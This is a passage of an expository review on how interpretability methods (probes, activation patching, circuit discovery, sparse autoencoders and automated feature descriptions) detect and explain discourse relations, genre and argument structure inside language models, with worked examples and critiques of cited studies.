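# Explaining in words what a language model represents about whole passages

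## Discourse-level properties and the internal states that may carry them

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent. *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Huber and Carenini, 2022) recounts that early work on the models of the late 2010s dealt mostly with syntax. Whole passages are harder to study. Someone reading a newspaper column notices that it is a column, that the second paragraph concedes an objection, and that a recommendation is coming. If a model computes anything comparable, researchers should be able to find it among the numbers and describe it in words. Several groups have built methods that attempt this, but it is often difficult to tell whether the resulting descriptions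 are correct.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It assigns each token position a vector (an ordered list of numbers), which each layer in turn takes as input and adds to. This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers, so a paragraph of 45 tokens produces more than a thousand activations, each with 1,024 numbers.

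Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head computes a weight for each pair of positions and copies information from one to the other in proportion to that weight. The MLP processes each position separately. In GPT-type models, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activation at the end of a sentence can reflect the next sentence only as a prediction. In BERT, a 2018 Google model that much of the older research used, each position can use information from both earlier and later positions.

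Researchers often use four tools to study activations. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence concedes a point. If the probe works on texts outside its training set, the activations contain information correlated with the property, but the model may not use that information.

Activation patching addresses the question of use. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace an activation in one run with its counterpart from the other, and check whether the output changes. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, offered a model two ways to continue "Bob is hungry": "he goes to the canteen", which fits after "so", and "the canteen is closed", which fits after "but". They then carried values from the "so" run over into the "but" run, one connection between components at a time, and defined the effect of a connection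 e as

g(e) = L(x_cf | do(E = e_ori)) − L(x_cf)

where x_cf is the input with "but", e_ori is the value of the connection in the run with "so", and L measures how strongly the model favours one continuation over the other. A large g(e) means that the choice depended on what passed along that connection.

Steering means adding a vector to activations while the model runs, for example the average difference between activations on formal and on casual texts. If the output becomes more formal, this shows that the direction can influence style. But a large enough addition can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so steering is weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

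An LLM judge is a language model that grades explanations against a written rubric, which makes it practical to score thousands of them. However, a judge that is given only the text can only grade whether an explanation fits that text.

### Four groups of discourse-level properties

A discourse-level property is a property of a passage that no single token has. These properties fall into four groups, which differ a good deal in how one could establish what a passage's properties are.

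The first group is discourse relations, the ways one stretch of text bears on another, such as cause, contrast or concession. Lascarides and Asher, in *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory*, compare "Max fell. John helped him up" with "Max fell. John pushed him" to show that readers put the events in opposite orders even though the two texts have the same form. In the second text, the push comes before the fall and explains it, although no word marks a cause. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition of such relations as meanings that "cannot be described in terms of the meaning of the segments in isolation". Trained readers judge which relation is correct, and they sometimes disagree.

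The second group, document attributes, includes genre, period and author. These properties are the easiest to score because the right answer is often recorded outside the text, on a title page or in a library catalogue.

The third group is the state of an argument or a story at a given point: what the writer has claimed so far, which objections are still open, which characters are present. It changes as the text goes on, and the meaning of later words depends on it. Lascarides and Asher give three sentences, each reporting a different plaintiff's complaint, followed by "But the jury didn't believe this." The word "this" can refer to the third complaint or to all three together, but not to the second alone.

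The last group is content the model has not yet written, such as an ending it is already writing toward. There is no text yet to check an explanation against. A researcher can let the model continue and compare the explanation with the result, though the model might have continued in several ways.

### Frameworks for discourse relations

Linguists have several systems for labelling the relations in the first group. Most of the labelled texts that researchers use to train and test probes for discourse relations use one of three such systems, and the choice of system affects which answers count as correct.

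Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) dates from about 1983. According to the RST site's *Intro to RST*, Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen were working on computer-based authoring and found no theory of discourse detailed enough to guide the programming. An RST analyst divides a text into elementary discourse units (typically clauses), joins adjacent units by relations, and then joins the resulting spans until one tree covers the whole text. In most relations one part, the nucleus, is more central to the writer's purpose than the other, the satellite. *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing* (2019) describes a test for telling them apart, in which deleting the nucleus makes the text incoherent but deleting the satellite does not. Some relations, such as List and Contrast, join parts of equal weight.

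RST defines its relations in terms of the writer's intentions. In the RST site's *Relation Definitions*, Evidence requires that the reader might not believe the nucleus as strongly as the writer wants, that the reader will find the satellite credible, and that understanding the satellite increases the reader's belief in the nucleus. For each condition, the analyst only has to find it plausible that the writer found the condition plausible. An RST label is thus one person's judgement of what another person was trying to do, and the theory allows more than one analysis of a text.

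In the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a large collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, annotators mark discourse relations, starting from connectives such as "because" and "however". Each relation has two arguments, Arg1 and Arg2. Where two adjacent sentences have no connective between them, annotators infer the relation and supply a connective that would fit. Webber, Prasad and colleagues count 15,544 implicit relations between sentences and 7,330 with an explicit connective in *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, so a method that detected only connectives would miss most of the relations between sentences.

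PDTB annotators do not build a tree over the whole text, which makes their work easier but leaves the larger structure unrecorded. The labels also depend heavily on the annotation rules. In the second edition, about 75% of the explicit cases of Contrast and Concession were labeled Contrast. For the third edition, annotators followed a rule that favored Concession wherever both could apply, and Contrast fell to 22%. A probe that learned the older labels would score worse on the newer ones even if the model had not changed.

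Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), developed by Asher and Lascarides, represents a text as a graph in which two units can have several relations at once. Zeldes and colleagues cite "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", where the second sentence both continues the narrative and contrasts with the first. Unlike in RST, new material can also attach to a non-adjacent segment, according to the summary page *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT)*.

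Part of the case for SDRT is that discourse structure explains how single words are interpreted. In one example from Lascarides and Asher, John has a great evening: he has a great meal, he eats salmon, he devours cheese, and he wins a dancing competition. The continuation "It was a beautiful pink" then sounds wrong, although the salmon is the obvious pink thing. The salmon elaborates on the meal, which elaborates on the evening, and by the dancing competition the text has moved on from the details of the meal. The structure therefore affects what "it" can refer to, and a model that handles such pronouns correctly has to compute something with a similar effect.

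### A worked passage

An invented passage shows what the labels amount to. It consists of a claim, a concession, a piece of evidence and a conclusion:

> [1] The night bus is worth what it costs. [2] True, most of its seats are empty. [3] The hospital's cleaners finish at two in the morning and have no other way home. [4] So the council should reject the proposed cut.

In RST terms, [2] is a Concession satellite of [1]. The writer accepts that the seats are empty and acknowledges that this looks incompatible with the claim, but still holds to it. Sentence [3] is an Evidence satellite of the span [1]–[2]. RST has no relation called "conclusion", so the natural choice for the last step is Evidence again, with [4] as the nucleus and [1]–[3] as the satellite. An analyst who read [4] as a rewording of the opening claim might choose Restatement instead.

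A PDTB annotator would instead label sentences [1] and [2] as Concession, subtype Arg1-as-denier, because [2] raises an expectation (that the bus is a waste) and [1] denies it. Sentences [2] and [3] are adjacent, so the annotator would probably supply a "but" and label them Concession too, with [3] as the denier. The "so" in [4] would mark a claim that follows from evidence. But [1] and [3] are neither adjacent nor joined by a connective, so the relation between them, on which the whole argument depends, would most likely have no entry. SDRT can link [3] both to the claim it supports and to the concession it answers.

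None of these relations belongs to a token. If the first sentence were "The night bus is a waste of money," [3] would count against that claim without any change to its own tokens. The connective "so" in [4] does signal the relation, but a reader would take [4] as the conclusion without it, and in "It rained, so the match was off" the same word signals an ordinary cause. The RST site makes the same point about a short abstract on Darwin as a geologist, in which the notion of evidence is "nowhere explicit." A version of the abstract that denied this notion would be incoherent but would not contradict itself.

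### Where a model might keep such a property

The activation at one token position can carry a relation that belongs to no single token, because an activation also depends on the context. There are at least three possibilities.

The model may store the property at a boundary token, such as the full stop after [3]. By then it has processed the claim, the concession and the reason, so one vector could encode that the writer has just supported the claim. To read it, a researcher can apply a probe to that single activation, or use a method that describes one vector in words, such as a natural language autoencoder. A researcher who picks the wrong position or layer may mistakenly conclude that the model has no such representation.

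Alternatively, the property may be spread over a span, as genre plausibly is. "Worth what it costs", "council" and "proposed cut" each weakly suggest local opinion writing, and perhaps no single activation indicates it strongly. Reading such a property requires activations from several positions. The simplest method is pooling, which combines them into one vector, usually by averaging. Averaging discards which position contributed what, so it suits genre better than relations. A concession, for example, has a direction. [2] is conceded to [1], and the reverse would be a different argument.

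The remaining possibility is that the property exists only in the attention between positions. An attention head processing [3] might put a large weight on [1] without any vector recording that the two are claim and evidence. A probe on a single activation or on an average would then find nothing, so a researcher would have to examine the attention weights themselves.

Huber and Carenini did so with BERT and Facebook's BART. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a stretch of text yields 144 tables of weights, one for each head. Many documents were too long for the models, so they moved a window along the text one token at a time and averaged the weights wherever windows overlapped. They then averaged over the tokens of each elementary discourse unit, in both directions, to get one number for every pair of units. They assumed that strongly connected units belong close together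 in the discourse tree, and used a standard parsing algorithm to turn these numbers into a tree. The trees from the best heads matched human analyses better than simple baselines did. The method recovers which units go together but not the type of relation between them, which Huber and Carenini left for later work. A single weight between [3] and [1] would look the same whether [3] supported the claim or undermined it.

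These possibilities can also combine. An attention head writes what it copies into the residual stream at the receiving position, so a link that is first an attention weight may, some layers later, be part of the vector at a boundary. Failing to find a property with one reading method is therefore little evidence about what other methods would find.

### The text, the representation and the model's own account

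Three kinds of statement about the night-bus passage sound similar. The first describes the text. For example, anyone can check "Sentence [2] is a concession" by reading the passage, without a model. RST labels are also of this kind. According to the RST site, the theory describes texts, not the processes of writing or understanding them.

"The activation at the end of [2] carries the information that the writer is conceding a point" describes a model's internal state. It can be false even though the first statement is true, because the model may not have computed that information. The reverse case matters more in practice. Suppose a model represents "most of its seats are empty" as the writer's real opinion. Then "the writer is attacking the bus" would be a correct explanation of its activation, but anyone who graded the explanation against the text would mark it wrong. A method whose explanations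 always agreed with the text would therefore be useless for finding such misreadings.

The last kind of statement is the model's own report of its reasoning. If asked why it wrote that the council should reject the cut, a model might answer that the cleaners need the bus. This answer is also generated text, and it may match the computation that produced [4] or may only be the reason a sensible person would give. A researcher can't tell which from the wording and would have to intervene, for example by patching the activations in [3] with those from a version in which the cleaners all drive home, and see whether the recommendation changes.

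## Discourse relations located with probes and circuits

Huber and Carenini's discourse trees give a rough idea of how much discourse structure an older model's attention weights contain. Huber and Carenini compared the trees with human RST analyses of 38 *Wall Street Journal* articles and scored them out of 100 by how many spans the two shared. BERT's best attention head scored 35.7 and BART's 39.1, compared with 9.3 for trees that always branch to the right and 72.0 for a parser trained on human analyses. A BERT with random weights scored 25.5, so only about ten points of BERT's score reflect anything the model had learned.

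The margin was smaller for dependency trees, in which each unit attaches to one other unit. On 20 documents from GUM, a collection of English texts in 12 genres, BERT matched 45.2% of the human attachments and BART 41.8%. A baseline that attaches every unit to the one before it matched 41.7%.

### Probes for relations and genres

These trees have no relation labels. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, trained probes to predict the labels from attention weights. They used DISRPT, a benchmark that puts corpora from several discourse frameworks into one format, and mapped the corpora's own labels onto 17 shared ones. This gave them 224,281 labeled relations in 13 languages. For each relation, they took the largest weight between the two spans in every attention head:

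C(i, j) = max X(i, j, k, l), for k in the first span and l in the second

where X(i, j, k, l) is the weight between tokens k and l in head j of layer i. They did the same within each span. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each relation becomes 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, from which a small classifier predicts the label.

The probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 was right 49.1% of the time. Eichin and colleagues also trained a single version of DisCoDisCo, an older classifier that works from the text itself, on all the data, and it reached 47.9%. The best probe beat that by 10.3 points. This comparison favors the probes, since separate versions of DisCoDisCo for each dataset did 17.8 points better than the single one.

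The results across languages are more convincing. A probe trained only on English relations reached 48.2% accuracy in Portuguese and 49% in Spanish. Its inputs are attention weights, not words, so it can't have memorized that "because" marks a cause, though a connective may attract attention in a recognizable way. In Aya-23-35B, the multilingual model with the best probes, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and leveled off around layers 10 to 15. The probes were weak on explanation and evaluation. They also labeled most comparisons as adversative, the class that includes contrast and concession, because some of the source corpora do not separate similarities from differences.

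Genre is easier to predict, but the results are harder to interpret. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, averaged Mistral-7B's activations over paragraph-sized chunks of text and trained simple classifiers on the averages. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall, weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier scored 0.98 on Mistral-generated text sorted into instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code. The best score was 0.71 on CORE, a collection of web texts with eight categories such as opinion and persuasion. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the generated text, with human review, and some labels are debatable. For example, in a story about an inventor, the paragraph describing his machine is labeled explanatory, while the paragraphs around it are labeled narrative.

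As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of Mistral with random weights. The trained model did better, and they concluded that their probes relied on true representations rather than spurious correlations, but this does not follow from the result. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so an average over a chunk roughly records which words occur in it, and a classifier can recognize code by its brackets and keywords. The trained model's higher score shows that training made the classes easier to separate, but better information about single words would have the same effect. If the probes relied on such information, one would expect the lower score on CORE, where the categories are more alike, although CORE also has more classes. A stronger test would change the genre while keeping topic and vocabulary constant.

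### Discursive circuits

Even a probe without such problems does not show whether the model uses the information. Miao and Kan addressed this with a task called Completion under Discourse Relation, which their "Bob is hungry" example illustrates. GPT-2 medium has to choose which of two listed continuations fits the connective. To build the items, Miao and Kan took annotated relations from existing corpora, swapped in up to five other connectives, and had GPT-4o-mini write a continuation for each. In one PDTB item, a chief executive resigns, "however" he will stay on as a director. When "so" replaces "however", the new continuation is that the company faced leadership challenges. There are 27,754 such pairs. One author checked 40 of them and found them all valid, though rather plain in style.

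Patching every connection in the model separately would be slow, so they used an approximation called attribution patching. For a connection e from component u to component v,

g(e) ≈ (z_u,ori − z_u,cf)ᵀ ∇_v L(x_cf)

where z_u,ori and z_u,cf are the outputs of u in the original run and in the run with the changed connective, and the gradient ∇_v L indicates how sensitive the model's preference is to what reaches v. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every connection at once, about a thousand times faster than patching. Miao and Kan averaged the scores over 32 items per relation and kept the connections with the largest absolute values. They call the result a discursive circuit.

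To evaluate a circuit, they ran the model with the changed connective, patched in only the circuit's connections from the original run, and measured how far the original preference returned:

faithfulness = ΔL_patch / ΔL_full, with ΔL = L(Arg2) − L(Arg2′)

Here L is the logit of a continuation (the model's raw score before it computes probabilities), Arg2 is the original continuation and Arg2′ is the new one. ΔL_full is the full model's logit difference between the two on the original input. On average, the correct continuation's logit was higher by 7.07 with the original connective, where Arg2 is correct, and by 6.59 with the changed one, where Arg2′ is correct. Before any patching, faithfulness is therefore about −6.59 / 7.07, or −93%. A circuit with 90% faithfulness raises the difference to about 6.4. Faithfulness in this sense does not show what information the circuit's connections carry.

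About 200 connections, or 0.2% of the model, were enough for roughly 90% faithfulness on average across 13 PDTB relations. Random sets of that size restored almost nothing. Miao and Kan also tested a known circuit for a different task, in which the model must complete "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John". This circuit leveled off at about 50% faithfulness, which suggests that the discursive circuits do something beyond general next-word prediction. But it matched or outperformed the discursive circuits on Conjunction and Equivalence, so the circuits for those two relations show little sign of being specific to discourse.

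A more serious limitation is that GPT-2 medium could not do the task at first. After training on the answer format alone, it chose correctly in 46% of the original items and 58% of the changed ones, which is close to chance. It reached 80% only after further training on held-out items of the same kind. The circuits were therefore found in a model that Miao and Kan had trained to choose continuations by their connectives, and the original GPT-2 may not have worked this way.

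Miao and Kan then applied the PDTB circuits to three other corpora: GUM with PDTB-style labels, GUM with RST labels, and an SDRT corpus of chat between players of the board game Catan. With about 200 connections, the PDTB circuits were nearly as faithful as circuits found on each corpus. Faithfulness was lowest on the Catan chat, at only 50% with 100 connections. They suggest that language models may encode a shared representation of discourse relations across frameworks.

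The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers first translated every RST and SDRT label into a PDTB label and used the connective that goes with it. RST's Evidence, Justify, Motivation and Cause all became Reason, with "because". They therefore tested the model on the same small set of connectives in every corpus. The translation also removed the difference between evidence and cause, on which the night-bus argument depends. The experiment does show that the circuits still work when the genre and style of the text change.

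Miao and Kan also asked which parts of a circuit are specific to discourse. They found separate circuits for antonymy, synonymy, negation, modality and coreference, and looked for connections that appear only in the discursive circuits. These connections mostly start in layers 8–16 and end in layers 10–20, with none in the lowest layers. The result fits the idea that models compute discourse relations from simpler linguistic features, but it depends on which features were chosen for comparison. A connection outside those five circuits might serve another linguistic feature that isn't specific to discourse.

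### Causation and antithesis

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied two relations in larger models that needed no extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model has to fill a blank with "able" or "unable". In "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", the relation is causation and the answer is "able". With "yet", it is antithesis and the answer is "unable". A model could solve these items by associating "so" with "able", so Bhattacharyya and Wein added negative verbs and explicit negation, which reverse the answers:

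| First clause | Answer after "so" | Answer after "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| John did not study hard | unable | able |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

ChatGPT generated 130 samples for training probes. Another 30, which the authors checked by hand, served as the test set. With no examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. The patching experiments used only items the model had answered correctly.

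They patched single activations from a source sentence into a base sentence with the other answer, for example from the "so" version of a sentence into the "yet" version, and computed the normalized logit difference:

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

LD is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LD ("able" minus "unable") is −3 in the "yet" sentence and +5 in the "so" sentence, and that patching one activation raises the "yet" sentence's LD to +1. Then NLD = (1 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 4/8 = 0.5. The patch has moved LD halfway from its "yet" value to its "so" value, and the model now answers "able" because LD is positive. In this example the answer flips once NLD passes 3/8, but the threshold differs from pair to pair. The same numbers would give a faithfulness of 1/5, or 20%, under Miao and Kan's definition, so scores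 from the two papers are not comparable.

The layers in which patching flips the answer depend on the token position. Replacing the output of the attention heads changed Llama's answer in early to middle layers at "so" or "yet", and in later middle layers at the last token. Replacing a layer's full output at the last token had little effect in the lower layers, and the answer flipped around layer 15 of 32. The prediction depends only on the final layer's output at the last token, so replacing that output would change the answer in any model. The informative result is therefore the layer where the flipping begins. These results most likely mean that the model processes the connective's contribution at the connective and has moved the result to the last position by about the middle of the network.

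Some of the findings have little to do with the relation itself. Layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push Llama toward "unable" whichever answer was right, and layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly toward "able". The circuits were also partly specific to the prompt. Bhattacharyya and Wein compared the 1,000 most important connections with and without examples in the prompt and found that 51% were the same, but only 33.9% for negative verbs.

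### Sensitivity to a connective

Every item in the two main tasks contains a connective, and the connective alone determines the relation. A vector that recorded only which connective had occurred could produce much of the patching effect at the connective's position. The negative verbs prevent the model from answering from the connective alone, because it must also take the first clause into account. But the model could still get every row of the table right by using only whether the connective is "so" or "yet" and whether the first clause sounds favorable. Probes on attention heads around layer 10 could predict the sentiment of both the verb and the whole clause, which is the information such a rule needs.

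Following this rule may be all it takes to understand "yet" in this sentence pattern, where the first clause raises an expectation and the connective indicates whether it holds. But many relations have no connective. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who finds it hard to think about food and is not hungry, where the listener has to supply the "because". The night-bus passage is harder still, since its third sentence answers an objection and supports a claim, and readers can recognize this only if they know something about buses and cleaners.

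Models seem to find implicit relations harder. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) reports that in earlier work, models answered questions about discourse relations better when an explicit connective was present. Eichin and colleagues suggest that connectives also made the task easier in their Thai corpus, which contains only explicit relations. Thai was the only language for which a probe trained on that language alone clearly beat the probe trained on all 13. Average accuracy over both kinds of relation is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on implicit ones.

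Miao and Kan ran one small experiment without connectives. They used pairs of sentences such as "Girls like math" and "Boys like sports", which a model could treat as a contrast or as two similar statements. They overwrote the activations in a given circuit with values from an unrelated sentence and measured how quickly the model's preference shifted toward that sentence. Overwriting the comparison circuits had the largest effect, and overwriting the conjunction circuit had hardly any. Miao and Kan take this as evidence that the model may be biased toward contrastive interpretations. The result is at least evidence that circuits found using connectives also matter in text without them. But GPT-4o-mini generated the 100 test items, which have no recorded right answer for the relation, and the comparison circuits may contain connections that many tasks need.

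A stricter test would be to find a circuit using explicit relations and then measure its faithfulness on annotated implicit ones. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, has suitable material for this, with separate tasks for detecting explicit connectives and for predicting which connective would fit between two sentences that lack one.

### Labels and pairs for checking explanations

A probe outputs a label and a circuit is a list of connections, so the researcher has to write any explanation in words, such as "the model expects an objection here." Some methods generate such explanations automatically, and the datasets in this section provide part of what is needed to check them.

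In annotated corpora, trained readers have labeled the relation between two spans. *DiscoExplorer* (Zeldes, 2026) presents a web interface for searching the DISRPT data in 16 languages by relation and by signals such as connectives, which should make it easier to collect, for example, concessions with and without "although". Automatic labels for new passages are less dependable. Ju and colleagues' text-based classifier averaged 71.28% accuracy on the 2025 DISRPT task.

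In the pairs from Miao and Kan and from Bhattacharyya and Wein, the first argument stays the same while the relation changes in a known way, so an explanation that is the same for both versions has missed the relation or describes an activation that does not contain it. The dataset's label describes the finished sentence, whereas the activation at "but" in "Bob is hungry, but" can contain only a prediction of the second argument. An explanation that named the closed canteen at this point would be a guess unless the prompt had already listed it as an option.

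Some researchers have also produced reference explanations in full sentences. In *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (2026), a language model receives two text spans with the correct label and explains the relation between them. A smaller model then learns to predict the label and the explanation together. These explanations show what a good answer might look like, but the language model wrote them from the text and the label, without seeing any activations. A verbalizer (a language model that takes activations as input and writes text about them) could match them closely just by recovering the text from the activations and explaining it.

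## Descriptions of features written from example passages

Probes and circuits require the researcher to choose a property in advance, whereas automated feature description starts from a unit inside the model. Researchers collect the excerpts on which the unit is most active, and a language model writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. The method works on thousands of units at once and can find properties that nobody thought to look for. Most of the phrases name words or topics, partly because of the units and partly because of the excerpts.

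### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Researchers first applied the method to neurons. A neuron is one number inside an MLP, which the model computes anew at each token position. Most neurons are active in several unrelated contexts, so no short phrase fits them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

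x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f(x) is a long list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets nearly all the values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, turned activations of 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 feature values, of which roughly 20 per token are not zero. They measured the loss of information with the fraction of variance explained:

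FVE = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

The fraction of variance explained is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reached about 0.75, so a list of their features leaves out about a quarter of the variance even before the features are described in words.

An ordinary SAE processes each activation separately, but a feature could still represent a property of the whole passage because each activation reflects the preceding text.

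### From excerpts to a phrase

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Their explainer, GPT-4, received token sequences with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short phrase describing the neuron. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used only this phrase to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a set of excerpts. They described about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way.

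In a post of the same name, OpenAI acknowledged that the phrases describe only the input text on which a neuron is active, not the neuron's effect later in the model. For example, a neuron that is active on periods might be counting sentences. "Periods" would then accurately describe when it is active but leave out that it tracks a property of the passage.

Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to SAE features and from GPT-4 to cheaper models. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, marking the active tokens and listing their activation strengths after each excerpt. This costs about $200 per million features. The 2023-style prompt is still in use, however. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes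 feature descriptions, has several for one feature of Gemma 2 27B. A newer prompt produced "sequence concepts", and the 2023-style prompt produced a sentence about the term "sequence" in code and technical documentation.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The simulation score is the correlation between the simulated activations s_t and the true ones a_t:

r = Σ(s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √[Σ(s_t − s̄)² · Σ(a_t − ā)²]

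where s̄ and ā are averages over the tokens. Within one excerpt, this correlation is undefined for a feature that stays constant. If a feature for newspaper columns has the same value at every token, then every a_t − ā is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

The published scores avoid this by pooling excerpts. As Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, each score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. The score is a single correlation over the tokens of all ten. A feature that is 1 throughout the first five excerpts and 0 throughout the others therefore has a well-defined score, and any description that lets the simulator tell the two sets apart can get a score of 1.

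A score for how well a description separates a feature's top excerpts from random ones is weak evidence about which property the feature represents. Suppose the five top excerpts are all columns about local services, and each concedes an objection. "Local opinion writing" and "concedes an objection" would score equally well, because random excerpts are unlikely to fit either description. Distinguishing the two would require control excerpts that include columns on the same topic without a concession.

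Pooling also doesn't keep the score from favoring recall (the share of the feature's active cases that the description covers) over precision (the share of the covered cases in which the feature is active). EleutherAI, a research organization, illustrates this problem with a feature for the word "stop". If the description is too broad, the simulator can mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. This is a serious weakness for discourse, where often only the context distinguishes a relation from the word that signals it.

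Paulo and colleagues proposed scores that treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model uses the description to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in each excerpt. In fuzzing, tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the language model decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so a gap between the scores can reveal this error. Detection is better suited to properties of whole passages because the language model doesn't have to judge where in the excerpt the feature is active. Fuzzing makes little sense for a feature that is active on every token, since no mark could be wrong.

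*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Two of its features, from Llama 3.2 1B, concern English style. One is active on conversational and narrative fragments and the other on formal or factual writing, so the method can describe at least some document attributes. But their descriptions also mention prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs, and a feature that responded only to such words would be active in much the same texts.

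Other features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. For such cases, they let the model write with and without an intervention on the feature, and measured how much likelier the description becomes given the altered text:

S = E[log p(z | altered text)] − E[log p(z | unaltered text)]

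where z is the description and p is the scoring model's probability. This could in principle help with content the model has not yet written. Like steering, though, it measures what the feature can cause, which may differ from its part in the model's ordinary planning.

### Short excerpts and marked tokens

Excerpts of 32 tokens are too short for many discourse relations. The night-bus passage has about 44 tokens, so an excerpt ending at the passage's last full stop would begin in the middle of [2] and leave out both the opening claim and the "True" that introduces the concession. The explainer could still identify a recommendation about a council budget, but not that the last sentence returns to the first. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to miss features that are active over longer contexts and left "long-range" features for future work. Longer excerpts would mean fewer examples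 per feature or a more expensive explainer.

The marks add to the problem. If the model stores the state of an argument at sentence boundaries, the explainer receives 40 excerpts with marked full stops, and "sentence endings" is the obvious answer. Bhalla and colleagues quote a published description of a Gemma feature as "Sentence endings or periods". That may be all the feature represents, but a feature that recorded something about the sentence just finished might receive the same description, particularly if the relevant sentence lay outside the excerpt.

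The choice of excerpts also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations are often concise and accurate for those examples but miss the rest, while descriptions based on examples from the whole range can be too broad. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that the strongest activations are not enough because a neuron's impact on the output is spread quite evenly across all inputs. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's description into separate, falsifiable conditions and groups similar ones. This helps with neurons that have several meanings, but a list of conditions still does not connect one sentence to another.

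### How often descriptions are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested the 2023 descriptions more strictly. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were about the top 0.6% of all neurons. For each description, they used GPT-3.5 to write 20 words or phrases that fit it and a sentence containing each one. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether these fit the description.

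The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons were active (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired neurons and descriptions. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a Wednesday class and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence.

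Huang and colleagues show with an example how such errors can coexist with high simulation scores. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is "2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random excerpts. If a proportion p of excerpts contain it, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p = 0.1%, the description would keep a perfect score 99.5% of the time, although half of what it covers is wrong. Across the 300 neurons, the simulation score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1. The sample contained only scores above 0.8, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the score is useless over its full range.

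Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions by intervening on the model. A model that completes "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2001 if researchers replace the activations of the neurons that carry the year with their values from "The year after 2000 is". Huang and colleagues used the descriptions to choose neurons for several such tasks, involving numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, swapping these neurons' activations changed the answer about as often as swapping those of randomly chosen neurons. Only the number neurons did better than random, and they still did far worse than neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words. The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered for the tasks, but the descriptions did little to help find them.

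These error rates apply to neurons of a 2019 model and may not hold for SAE features. Still, Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar gap between description and effect in a small experiment on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like the one about Mary giving a beer to John. It was still correct on 98% of the prompts after the removal of 15 SAE features that were active mainly for particular names. More selective features, which are easier to describe, tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56).

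Discourse relations would be harder to test this way. Huang and colleagues treat a description as a set of strings, which works for "days of the week" but not for "concession", because the same words can be a concession in one passage and evidence in another. The test would need whole passages in which the relation changes but the words stay as similar as possible.

### Training features to persist

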